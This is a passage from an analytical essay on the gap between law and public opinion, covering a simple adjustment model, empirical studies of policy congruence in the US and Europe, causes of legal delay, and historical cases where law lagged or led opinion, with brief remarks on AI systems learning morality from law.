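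More generally, if opinion rises by r points a year, the gap settles at r/k points. Dividing the gap by r gives a delay of 1/k years, which does not depend on r. With k at 0.1, if opinion rose by only 1 point a year, the gap would settle at 10 points, but the delay would still be ten years. If opinion stopped rising, the gap would halve about every seven years. Halving k to 0.05 would double the delay to twenty years.

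The model is useful for thinking about delay, but its assumptions are strong:

- One scale fits both law and opinion, and a given number means the same thing for each. This is doubtful even for cannabis, because 64% support for legalisation does not mean that the average person wants the law at 64.
- The law moves smoothly. A single statute usually stays put for years and then changes in a day, so the model suits the average of many laws better than any one of them.
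- The value of k is the same for every subject and every size of gap, and in both directions.
- Opinion affects the law, but the law does not affect opinion.
- Opinion keeps rising at the same speed, which can't last long on a scale that ends at 100.
- Lawmakers are aiming at what the average citizen wants.

Dropping the last assumption changes the result most. Suppose lawmakers always aim 15 points below public opinion, perhaps because a powerful group wants stricter rules. The equation becomes dL/dt = k(M − 15 − L), and the gap settles at 15 + 20 = 35 points. A researcher who attributed the whole gap to delay would conclude that the law was 17.5 years behind, although slowness accounts for only ten of those years. If opinion then stopped rising, the gap would shrink towards 15 points and stay there.

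### Evidence from the United States

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, used American polls and policies from 1935 to 1979 to test whether policy moved in the same direction as opinion. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the approach by asking whether spending on space exploration declines when public support for it declines over some period. Page and Shapiro found "considerable congruence" between changes in opinion and changes in policy, a use of "congruence" that is closer to what later writers call responsiveness. The agreement was strongest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent.

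They also concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they cautioned against assuming that government was responsive everywhere. This is good evidence that American policy tended to follow opinion. It is less useful for measuring the delay, because opinion and policy can change in the same direction whether the changes are one year apart or ten.

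Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared the laws that states had in force with public opinion in each state on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement and education. National polls contain too few people from small states, so Lax and Phillips used statistical methods to estimate each state's opinion. Policy was highly responsive to opinion on the particular policy, even after they controlled for other influences, but it matched majority opinion only half the time.

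These two findings are compatible. If every state adopted a policy only once 65% of its people wanted it, states with more support would be much more likely to have the policy, which is responsiveness, but a state where 58% wanted it would go without. This pattern could result from delay, if legislatures take a long time to act on a new majority, or from a permanent bias towards the existing law. Lax and Phillips's headline figures fit either explanation.

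A legislature that tossed a coin on each yes-or-no policy would match the majority half the time, which makes a result of one half sound especially bad. Matsusaka drew this comparison in an earlier study of ten high-profile issues in all 50 states. Policy matched the majority in 59% of the 500 cases, about 45 more than expected from coin-tossing. But a low rate of congruence doesn't mean that states decide at random, because random decisions would show no responsiveness to public opinion.

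Polls can misrepresent what people would choose if the decision were theirs. To avoid this problem, Matsusaka (2024, draft) used states where citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on whether to keep a new law. He compared 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 such laws in nine states with the results in the legislators' own districts. Legislators voted with the district majority 66% of the time. These laws are unusual because each had opponents determined enough to organise a petition, and legislators may agree with their districts more or less often on less contested laws.

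The published article (Matsusaka 2025) still gives about half as the usual finding for how often policies match public opinion. The 66% for legislative votes may be higher partly because each vote is a new decision, whereas the policies in force include old ones that no current member has voted on. If so, much of the mismatch comes from laws that legislators have left unchanged, but neither figure tests this.

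In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2017), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw come closest to measuring how law changes over time. They used data from 1936 to 2014 to test whether the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in the liberalism of its policies. It did, more strongly on social issues than on economic ones. Large shifts in policy built up from small steps over many years, and policy became more responsive to opinion over the period. Changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to opinion, so sitting politicians seem to have adapted to what the public wanted.

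This fits the adjustment model fairly well, at least for policy in the aggregate, but it doesn't supply the numbers needed to apply the model. Scores for how liberal the public is and how liberal the laws are use different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how far behind the law is. A state's overall score can also rise steadily while one of its statutes stays unchanged for sixty years.

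### Evidence from Europe

In the broadest European study, *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018) compared public opinion with the law on 20 specific policies in 31 countries. They took questions from cross-national surveys between 1998 and 2013 and checked each country's law at the time of the survey. They graded each policy as absent, partly in place or fully in place. A ban on smoking in bars with many exceptions, for example, counted as partly in place. To measure congruence, they reduced the grades to yes or no and checked whether each matched the majority view among people who expressed one.

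Policies with more public support were more likely to be in place, and the law matched the majority in 63% of cases, 13 points better than a coin toss. A match was more likely when the majority was larger and when the issue got more press coverage. The only political institution with a clear effect was a second chamber of parliament. The predicted rate of a match was 57% with a second chamber and 69% without one.

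The subject of the law mattered much more than the country. Every country in the sample had a policy on military involvement in Afghanistan that matched majority opinion, but only 7% had a matching law on warning labels for alcoholic drinks. Countries with greater public support for banning plastic waste from landfills were less likely to have the ban. A single lag or a single k for the law as a whole would hide these differences. Rasmussen and colleagues chose 20 policies that surveys had covered. This is not a random sample, but they argue that the mixture of subjects and the use of several surveys reduce the risk of bias.

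Rasmussen and colleagues found that the link between opinion and policy appeared to weaken over the years in Europe, though they suspect this may be because the later surveys covered more countries. Caughey and Warshaw found that the link strengthened in the American states.

### Moral questions and the order of events

Most of these studies mix moral questions with many other policy questions. Someone who wants warnings on wine bottles may not think it immoral to sell wine without them, and most people's views on the retirement age may not be moral judgments either. So a rate of congruence for policy in general may not apply to the laws an AI would learn right and wrong from.

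In the European data, the law matched majority opinion on embryonic stem cell research in 81% of countries, on adoption by same-sex couples in 77%, on abortion in 74%, on same-sex marriage in 63%, and on experiments on animals such as dogs and monkeys in 52%. These five moral issues average about 69%, somewhat above the figure for all 20 issues. The comparison is rough, because the gap is small and others might choose a different five, but it doesn't suggest that European law matched opinion less often on moral questions than on others. Caughey and Warshaw's stronger result for social issues is consistent with this, though "social issues" is a wider category than morality.

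It is harder to establish whether law or opinion changed first. Rasmussen and colleagues measured both at the same time, and they state that either could have influenced the other. If a parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2001 and a majority came to support it by 2006, a survey in 2008 would find that law and opinion matched. A researcher who took this as proof that law follows opinion would be wrong, because the law changed first.

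Studies that follow opinion and policy over time can better show which changed first. Caughey and Warshaw found that opinion predicts later policy, so it is unlikely that politicians led the public in every case. But an earlier change doesn't necessarily cause a later one. A national protest movement could persuade the public in two years and the legislature in six, and it might have persuaded the legislature even if public opinion had not changed. To tell whether opinion caused the legal change, researchers would need polls that repeated the same moral question over several decades, in many places that changed their laws at different times, as well as evidence of why legislators voted as they did.

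## Why law changes later than opinion

### Maine and Dicey

Lawyers noticed the gap between law and opinion long before opinion polls existed. In *Ancient Law* (1861), Henry Maine wrote that in what he called progressive societies "social necessities and social opinion are always more or less in advance of Law". Lawmakers can nearly close the gap, but it tends to reopen because these societies keep changing while their law is stable. Maine thought a people's happiness depended on how promptly the gap was narrowed.

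He named three means of narrowing the gap between law and opinion, which he believed always appeared in the same order. The first is legal fictions, which are assumptions that hide a change in a rule by leaving its wording the same. For example, the English Court of Queen's Bench took cases from another court by accepting the false statement that the defendant was already in the custody of the royal marshal. The second is equity, a body of principles that judges openly apply in place of the older law because they think the principles have a higher authority. The third is legislation, which binds people because of who enacted it, whatever its principles.

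In *Law and Public Opinion in England* (1905), the English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote that the opinion that changes the law has often been the one that prevailed "some twenty or thirty years" earlier. He attributed the delay to the age of politicians. Most leading members of Parliament were over forty and had formed their convictions in early manhood, so the lawmakers of 1850 might enact the opinions of 1830. A movement could therefore have its greatest effect on legislation just as younger people were abandoning it.

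Dicey had no polls, and he counted some of his longest delays from the publication of a book. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 and England did not fully accept free trade until 1846, but reformers spent much of those 70 years persuading the public, so the delay between public opinion and law was presumably much shorter. Caughey and Warshaw's finding that sitting politicians adapt to what the public wants also counts against Dicey's explanation, at least in the modern American states.

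### Veto points and constitutional entrenchment

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a bill. In the United States, a federal bill normally needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In April 2013, a proposal to extend background checks to gun sales at gun shows and online failed in the Senate because it needed 60 votes and received 54. In national polls at the time, more than 80% of respondents supported wider checks.

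How long a supermajority rule delays reform depends on how fast opinion is moving. If support rises by 2 points a year, requiring 60% instead of 50% adds five years. At half a point a year, it adds twenty. If support levels off at 58%, the reform never passes. These figures hold only if legislators vote as their constituents would, and the 2013 vote shows that they may not.

A veto point is especially hard to get past when the reform would weaken the people who control it. Before 1832, many seats in the House of Commons belonged to "rotten boroughs", where a patron controlled a handful of voters. According to Dicey, most of the middle class wanted parliamentary reform some years before Parliament passed it, and the unreformed Parliament was the obstacle.

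A rule written into a constitution is harder to change than an ordinary statute. Amending the US Constitution usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. In 1972 Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal legal rights regardless of sex. Polls showed that most Americans supported it, but only 35 states had ratified it when the deadline passed in 1982. Thirteen states are enough to block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous contain fewer than one in twenty Americans. The same procedure also makes mistakes hard to undo. Americans wrote Prohibition into the Constitution in 1919, and after they turned against it, they needed another amendment to end it in 1933.

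### Legislative time and unenforced laws

A reform with no serious opposition can still wait, because a legislature has limited time. In June 2018 a British bill to make "upskirting" (secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes) a specific offence came up late on a Friday, when a single member's objection could stop it, and one member objected. The public outcry persuaded the government to bring in its own bill, which became law in February 2019. Most reforms get less attention and can wait for many years.

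Parliament has often changed a single legal principle in many small steps. Dicey attributed this to an English preference for gradual legislation, and each step takes time. In 1816 Parliament limited the pillory to a few crimes, and it abolished the punishment only in 1837. It cut the number of capital offences from at least 160 to two through a long series of Acts, most of them between 1827 and 1861. Midway through these reforms, the law reflected a mixture of old and new views about punishment.

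Old laws can survive because officials stop enforcing them. Nobody suffers enough to campaign for repeal, and a legislator who proposes it may seem to be recommending the conduct. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and rarely prosecuted anyone for it. In the 1960s an official commission recommended dropping the offence, but the legislature kept it after opponents argued that repeal would look like approval of infidelity. The legislature repealed the law in 2024.

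A law can also stay out of court because it is rarely enforced. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but almost never prosecuted users. When married couples and a doctor challenged the ban, the US Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1961, largely because they faced no real threat of prosecution. Campaigners then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and the police arrested two of its leaders. This gave the court a case it was willing to decide, and it struck down the ban in 1965.

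### Precedent

Judges follow earlier decisions so that similar cases get similar results, and lower courts must follow higher ones. An outdated rule can therefore last until a suitable case reaches a court with the power to change it. English judges long accepted a statement by the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, first published in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. They began making exceptions in 1949, for example where a court order had already separated the couple, but the highest court did not abandon the rule until 1991.

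Lord Lane, who heard that case in the Court of Appeal, said the judges were removing a fiction rather than creating a new offence. Maine had described this habit 130 years earlier. While a case is being argued, English lawyers assume that an existing rule covers it. Once the court has ruled, they admit that the decision has changed the law. This lets judges adapt the law without appearing to, but it also leaves the old wording in place after the rule has changed. An AI trained on that wording could easily miss the change.

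### Lawmakers who misjudge their voters

In a 2018 study, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American state politicians to estimate their constituents' views on several issues, then compared the estimates with survey data. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it by more. This is some reason to doubt Nay's trust in legislators to interpret polls well.

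Such errors can delay legal change even when legislators want to follow the public. If support for a liberal reform is rising by 2 points a year and legislators underestimate it by 10 points, they will act five years late. The same bias could make them act early on a conservative reform.

### Unequal influence

These obstacles tend to weaken as a majority grows, although entrenchment may not. Unequal influence is a separate cause, because a group with money or access can keep the law from matching majority opinion as long as it has that advantage.

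Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known American test in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, to estimate the views of average citizens (at the 50th percentile of income) and the affluent (at the 90th). They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether each change happened within four years. With the views of the affluent and interest groups held constant, a change had about a 30% chance of happening whether few or many average citizens wanted it. With the views of average citizens and interest groups held constant, the chance rose from about 18% when 20% of the affluent supported a change to about 45% when 80% did. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent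 influence" on policy.

Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected that the two income groups agree too often for this method to separate their effects. Their views correlated at 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the method still yielded an estimate of essentially no influence for average citizens.

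Bashir also looked at the 185 questions on which median-income and affluent Americans took opposite sides. The median-income group got the outcome it wanted 47% of the time. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich almost always win, but it doesn't show that the groups had equal influence. When they disagreed, median-income people were more likely to oppose change, and a system with many veto points usually leaves things as they are, so a group that opposes change can get the outcome it wants without influencing the decision. The affluent faced the same veto points. Changes that at least 80% of them favoured happened 52% of the time, compared with 47% for changes that median-income people favoured as strongly.

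Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticised a related method from Gilens's earlier work, which keeps only the questions on which income groups differ by more than 10 points. Enns argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group of cases disappears or reverses when a researcher combines them. Some invented figures show how:

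| Who supports the policy more | Support among the poor | Share of such policies adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 30% |
| The rich | 40% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair of rows, adoption is 10 points higher where support among the poor is 20 points higher. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is flat, so a researcher who combined them would conclude that poor people's views made no difference.

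In the invented figures, a policy that 80% of the poor want still passes less often than one that only 40% of them want but that the rich want more. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) raised this point with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*. He accepted the criticism of the method but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, since proposals do pass more often when the affluent are keener on them than other groups are. Enns replied that this may not benefit the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, but most of the affluent did not want it to pass.

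In an earlier exchange between the two sides, Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if lawmakers represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns responded that this claim rested on 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those 20 could still matter a lot if they included major laws on tax or abortion.

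In his 2026 article, Enns finds that policy follows the public as a whole, even after he takes interest groups into account. He doesn't claim to have shown that middle-income and affluent people are equally influential. Their views correlate at 0.94 before any correction for survey error, so he thinks the data can't show whose opinion counts. The "affluent" in these studies are people at the 90th income percentile, which meant a family income of about $155,000 in 2022. Two teachers in California might earn that much, so the data contain almost nothing about billionaires.

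There is even less evidence on moral questions. Religious and moral policy was one of four main areas in the data, but Bashir notes that a number of the entries in that area are similar questions about reproductive rights. Unequal influence could plausibly explain why some laws never match majority opinion, but these studies can't show how often it keeps moral views out of the law.

### Delay as a filter

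Maine wanted the gap between law and opinion closed promptly, but he also wanted restraints on legal change. J. H. Morgan, who introduced the 1917 edition of Maine's *Ancient Law*, wrote that Maine seemed to hope for a written constitution like the American one, as protection against "the caprice of a single assembly". Defenders of slow legal change usually add that people need stable rules to plan. Someone who takes out a twenty-year loan or writes a will relies on the law staying roughly as it is.

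People's need to plan is a good reason to warn them before a law changes, but it doesn't require legislators to wait decades. They can delay the starting date of a reform or exempt existing contracts. The argument also applies poorly to many moral laws, such as those allowing the pillory, because hardly anyone had made long-term plans that depended on them.

To filter out passing moods, the legal process has to require support that lasts, for instance through repeated votes over several years. Delay alone is not enough, because a parliament that always enacted the majority view of twenty years earlier would still enact every mood. A rule that required ten years of unbroken majority support would stop an eight-year mood, but it would also delay every lasting change by ten years.

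The opinion behind England's repeal of its usury laws later faded. These laws limited the interest that lenders could charge. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his attack on them in 1787, and Parliament finished repealing them in 1854. By then, Dicey writes, the public was already beginning to listen to opponents of Bentham's school. In 1900 Parliament passed a new Act to control moneylenders. The 67-year delay did not keep Bentham's opinion out of the law, which then stayed that way for 46 years. A defender of delay could reasonably answer that a view held for two generations is not a passing mood. But then delay protects the law only from brief moods, not from opinions that last as long as this one did.

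The change of mind about Roman Catholics lasted. Dicey says that before 1800 "Englishmen of intelligence" no longer thought Catholicism could rightly be a crime, and had begun to doubt that it justified keeping people out of politics. Parliament relaxed the penal laws in 1778 and 1791 but did not give Catholics substantial political equality until 1829. Judged by educated opinion, the last thirty years or so of delay filtered out no passing opinion and kept Catholics out of Parliament. However, many historians think that most of the British public still opposed the 1829 Act. If they are right, Parliament acted before the majority agreed, and a stricter filter would have made Catholics wait longer.

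Both examples come from Dicey, who chose them to show how slowly English law changed, so they can't show how often delay prevents a mistake. He also thought that delay could alter a reform or prevent it. In 1785 Parliament rejected a plan by the prime minister, William Pitt, to abolish 36 rotten boroughs and compensate their owners. The Reform Act of 1832 rested on different principles and had different supporters. Dicey called it a superstition that reformers who fail in their own lifetimes can count on winning later.

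### Calabresi's proposal

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed a remedy in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Judges already revise old precedents that no longer fit the rest of the law, and he wanted to let them treat obsolete statutes in a similar way. A court would ask whether a statute still fitted the surrounding law and whether a majority would be likely to support it today. If not, the court could narrow the statute, refuse to apply it, or warn the legislature that it might do so. The legislature could pass the law again if it disagreed. This would shift the burden of getting a bill past the veto points from an old law's opponents to its supporters.

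The main objection is that unelected judges would set aside laws that elected legislators had passed and never repealed. Judges have no special skill in measuring public opinion, and they can't easily tell whether a legislature has left a law alone out of approval or neglect. Re-enactment is only a partial safeguard, because a statute that 55% of senators still supported might still lack the 60 votes needed to bring it back. Calabresi replied that judges already get rid of outdated statutes by straining their wording or stretching the constitution, and that it would be better to do this openly.

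As a judge in 1996, Calabresi voted to strike down New York's ban on assisted suicide as it applied to doctors helping terminally ill patients. He thought the original basis for the ban, first enacted in 1828, had largely disappeared. He left open whether the legislature could pass it again if it clearly stated its reasons. But the ban was hardly a forgotten law, since a state task force had reviewed it in 1994 and unanimously recommended keeping it. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in 1997.

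## Historical cases in which opinion or law moved first

In several well-known cases the law changed after public opinion did, sometimes decades later, as veto points, precedent and crowded timetables would lead one to expect. In others the law changed first, and the public took a generation or more to agree.

The table dates a change in opinion to the first poll in which more than half of respondents took the new position. For periods before polling, it uses the best available substitute, such as a petition or referendum.

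| Case | Change in opinion | Change in law | Lag or lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, United States | 2011 | 2015 | lag of 4 years |
| Cannabis, US federal law | 2013 | general ban still in force in October 2026 | lag of at least 13 years |
| Assisted dying, England and Wales | 1984 or earlier | bill rejected in September 2026 | lag of at least 42 years |
| Interracial marriage, United States (personal approval) | 1997 | 1967 | lead of 30 years |
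| Interracial marriage, United States (opposition to bans) | between 1965 and 1972 | 1967 | between a 2-year lag and a 5-year lead |
| Ban on interracial marriage in Alabama's constitution | 1997 (national approval) | 2000 | lag of 3 years |
| Gay sex, United States (moral acceptance) | 2010 | 2003 | lead of 7 years |
| Death penalty for murder, Britain | 2014 at the earliest | 1965 | lead of at least 49 years |
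| Abortion, United States | no matching change | 2022 | none: the law moved away from the majority |
| Death penalty for theft from a house, England | 1769 or earlier (jury verdicts) | 1832 | lag of at least 63 years |
| Slave trade, Britain | 1792 (petitions) | 1807 | lag of about 15 years |
| Women's suffrage, Switzerland | 1971 (male voters) | 1971 | none |

### Opinion first

In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which defined marriage in federal law as the union of one man and one woman. Most Americans agreed with it. In a Gallup poll that March, only 27% of adults said the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid (Gallup 2026). Gallup first found a majority in favour, 53%, in May 2011. Four years later, in June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry.

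Many states had acted sooner. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, when only about four in ten Americans were in favour, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025). Massachusetts law was seven years ahead of national opinion, though probably not as far ahead of opinion within the state.

The four-year lag also depends on the threshold for a majority and on whose opinion is counted. Support first reached 60% in May 2015, the month before the ruling, so a 60% threshold leaves almost no lag. It first reached two-thirds in 2018, so by that threshold the ruling came three years early. Party makes a bigger difference. More than half of Democrats have backed same-sex marriage since 2004, 11 years before *Obergefell*, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025). Republicans had majorities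 in favor only in 2021 and 2022, the first of them six years after the ruling.

The order of the questions also affects the measured level of support. In May 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions about gay rights, and 42% of respondents said the law should recognise these marriages. In July 2004 it left out the earlier questions, and support was 32%. Support grew by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year, so a ten-point difference corresponds to roughly six years of lag. Some of the difference may be chance, since Gallup asked only half its sample the question in July.

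US support for same-sex marriage has since slipped from 71% in 2023 to 65% in May 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that most of the drop is among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. An Economist/YouGov poll in July 2026 found lower overall support, with 54% in favor and 13% not sure, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*.

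Some politicians want to reverse the legal change as well. Legislators in at least 11 states have recently proposed bans on same-sex marriage, though most of the bills made little progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). The Supreme Court has declined to hear an appeal asking it to overturn *Obergefell*.

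Federal law on cannabis has begun to change, but only for medical products. The Justice Department (2026) announced in April that it was placing cannabis products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or covered by a state medical licence in Schedule III of the federal list of controlled drugs, which includes ketamine and anabolic steroids. Cannabis had been in Schedule I, which includes heroin and is for drugs that the government considers to have no accepted medical use. Moving a drug to Schedule III loosens the restrictions on research but does not legalise the drug (National Law Review, *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused*, 2026).

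In June and July the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held hearings on whether to move all other cannabis products. Its chief administrative law judge paused the process on 29 September to consider a report that criticised how the FDA evaluates drugs. By mid-October the two sides were arguing about whether to hold more hearings. Opponents have also gone to court to reverse the medical change, and Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) gives February 2027 as the proposed date for final briefs. Some supporters of reform also dislike the new rules. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that they make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but that cannabis isn't one.

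It isn't clear whether the April order should count as the end of a lag. In a 1999 Gallup poll, 73% of Americans wanted doctors to be able to prescribe marijuana. The law lagged behind opinion by at least 27 years if Schedule III counts as the matching change, and the lag continues if only full legality counts.

Few Americans seem impatient for looser marijuana laws, perhaps because more than half already live where state law allows recreational use. In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of respondents said their own state's marijuana laws were about right, 21% said too strict and 19% said not strict enough. Surveys of this kind leave out people in prison, including those serving sentences for drug offences.

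The law on assisted dying in England and Wales has lagged behind public opinion for decades. The Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to help someone end their life. In the 1984 British Social Attitudes survey, about three-quarters of respondents said the law should allow doctors to end the life of a patient who has a painful incurable disease and asks to die. Later surveys found similar support. The survey covers people in private households, so it leaves out residents of hospices and care homes, who have more reason than most to care about the question.

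Parliament has come close to legalising assisted dying. The House of Commons passed a bill in 2025 by 23 votes. A handful of members of the House of Lords then tabled so many amendments that the bill ran out of time, as LBC's *Assisted dying bill rejected by MPs* explains. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, introduced a nearly identical bill in June 2026, for adults with less than six months to live. The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. The government took no side, so MPs voted by conscience.

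MPs may have voted against the bill without rejecting the principle of assisted dying. Many of the objections reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) concerned safeguards, such as how to protect disabled people from pressure and whether a doctor can reliably say that someone has six months left to live. A group of specialists in law and medicine called the bill "not good law", according to Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* (2026). Someone can support assisted dying when a pollster asks a one-sentence question and still oppose a long bill that would legalise it. That would explain part of the 42 years, but probably not most of it, because parliaments in other countries have passed assisted dying laws.

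### Law first

When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down all remaining bans in *Loving v. Virginia*. Approval was 20% a year later and first passed half in 1997, 30 years after the ruling, when it reached 64%. By 2021 it was 94% (Gallup, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021).

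Most of that lead disappears when pollsters ask about the law instead of the marriages themselves. In January 1965, Gallup found that 48% of adults approved of laws making marriage between black and white people a crime and 46% disapproved. *Most Americans are now opposed to laws against interracial marriage* (Garcia, Lewis and Ford-Robertson, 2015) reports that only 36% favoured such laws by 1972. Opponents of the bans therefore became a majority within about five years of the ruling, and possibly before it. In the late 1960s many Americans evidently disapproved of these marriages but did not want the police to prevent them.

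Garcia and colleagues also used survey data to measure the share of people who both opposed the bans and had eaten dinner at home with someone of another race in the past year. That share rose from 17% in 1973 to 38.5% in 1996. If social acceptance requires such behaviour as well as stated opinion, one could reasonably conclude that *Loving* was more than 30 years ahead of it.

The national figures largely reflect white opinion, because most Americans were white. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white adults. That was the first reading by race, so a majority of non-white Americans may well have approved before the court ruled. The 1958 poll may have left them out. Gallup describes its 4% approval figure as a share of Americans, but HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes* describes it as a share of whites.

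Opinion also differed by region. In 1965, 72% of Southern whites approved of bans on interracial marriage, compared with 42% of whites elsewhere. Alabama's 1901 constitution forbade the legislature from ever legalising marriage between a white person and a black person. The clause had no force after 1967, but it stayed in the text until voters removed it in a referendum in November 2000, with about 40% voting to keep it. Approval of interracial marriage in the South rose from 33% in 1991 to 59% in 2002. If Alabama was typical, majority approval came at most nine years before the clause was removed, but decades after the ban lost its force.

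Britain's abolition of the death penalty is a clearer case of the law leading, because pollsters asked about the law itself. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, both times on a free vote. Polls in the 1960s generally found that about two-thirds or more of the public wanted to keep the death penalty. MPs voted several times over the next 25 years on bringing it back, and refused each time.

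British Social Attitudes has asked since 1986 whether death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes. About three-quarters of respondents said yes at first, and the figure first fell below half in 2014, to 48%. Some respondents were undecided, so there was still no majority for abolition, and the law led majority opinion by at least 49 years. Support in other polls varies with whether the question is about murder in general or about terrorism and the killing of children. The survey does not cover Northern Ireland, where the death penalty for murder lasted until 1973.

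Anyone who treated Britain's murder statutes in 1970 as a record of public values would have wrongly concluded that the British opposed execution. Many people would say the statutes were still a better moral guide than the polls. That is a judgment of critical morality, and it suggests that a developer who always followed opinion where it differed from law would sometimes make an AI system worse.

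### Abortion after *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, decided in June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the US Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The ruling overturned *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and let each state set its own rules. About a dozen states now ban nearly all abortions. Three months before the ruling, 61% of adults told Pew that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62% in July 2022 and 63% in April 2024.

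No change in opinion corresponds to the change in law, so this case has no lag or lead. Congruence between law and opinion fell, at least nationally. The effect within individual states is less clear, because some of the bans are in states where opposition to abortion is strongest. Ballot measures suggest that legislatures can misjudge opinion even in conservative states. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove the right to abortion from the state constitution. In Florida, 57% voted in 2024 to add such a right, but amendments there require 60%, so a ban after about six weeks of pregnancy remained in force.

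The wording of the question matters here too. The Mississippi law the court upheld banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and polls found Americans much more evenly divided on a limit of that kind. All these surveys interviewed only adults, so they leave out pregnant girls under 18, whom the bans also affect.

*Loving* and *Dobbs* both put the law at odds with majority moral opinion, the first on interracial marriage and the second on abortion. People now describe *Loving* as ahead of its time because most Americans later came to approve of interracial marriage. A pollster in 1968, when approval was at 20%, could not have known that they would. If most Americans came to oppose legal abortion by 2050, the same method would record *Dobbs* as a legal lead of 28 years. So nobody can identify a lead when the law changes. A developer who finds that a recent law conflicts with the polls can't tell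 from that conflict alone whether the public will come to agree with the law.

In the United States, the law on gay sex changed before most people considered gay relationships morally acceptable. In May 2003, 44% of Americans told Gallup that such relations were morally acceptable, while 52% said they were morally wrong. The next month, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas*. A majority first called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2010, seven years after the ruling. A series of national polls can't show whether such rulings themselves change attitudes, though experiments can test this.

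### Evidence from before opinion polls

From 1713, English law imposed the death penalty for stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house. Juries often found that the stolen goods were worth 39 shillings, whatever their real value, so the thief escaped hanging. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone called similar verdicts on other thefts "a kind of pious perjury". When Parliament raised the threshold to £5 in 1827, reformers complained that juries began valuing goods at £4 19s. Parliament abolished the death penalty for this offence in 1832, at least 63 years after juries had begun to avoid it.

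These verdicts are better evidence than most polls in one respect, because jurors were deciding whether a real person would die. But only men with enough property could serve on juries. This excluded women and the poor, although the poor were much more likely to be on trial. A juror who pitied one servant might also have supported the death penalty for theft in general. He may have thought that the threat of hanging was useful and that other juries should enforce it.

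Parliament received about a hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792, the latter with some 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade by 1796, but the House of Lords did not agree, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. If 1792 marks the change in opinion, the law lagged by 15 years.

The petitions don't show that a majority wanted abolition. The signatures amounted to roughly 4% of the population of Great Britain, though a much larger share of its adult men, who did most of the signing. Opponents of abolition had less reason to petition while the law was on their side. Organised petitioning largely stopped during the wars with revolutionary France, so it is hard to say what people thought in 1800. The petitions also leave out the enslaved people in Britain's colonies, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. If their opinion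 had counted, the law would have been behind opinion from the start, and 15 years would grossly underestimate the delay.

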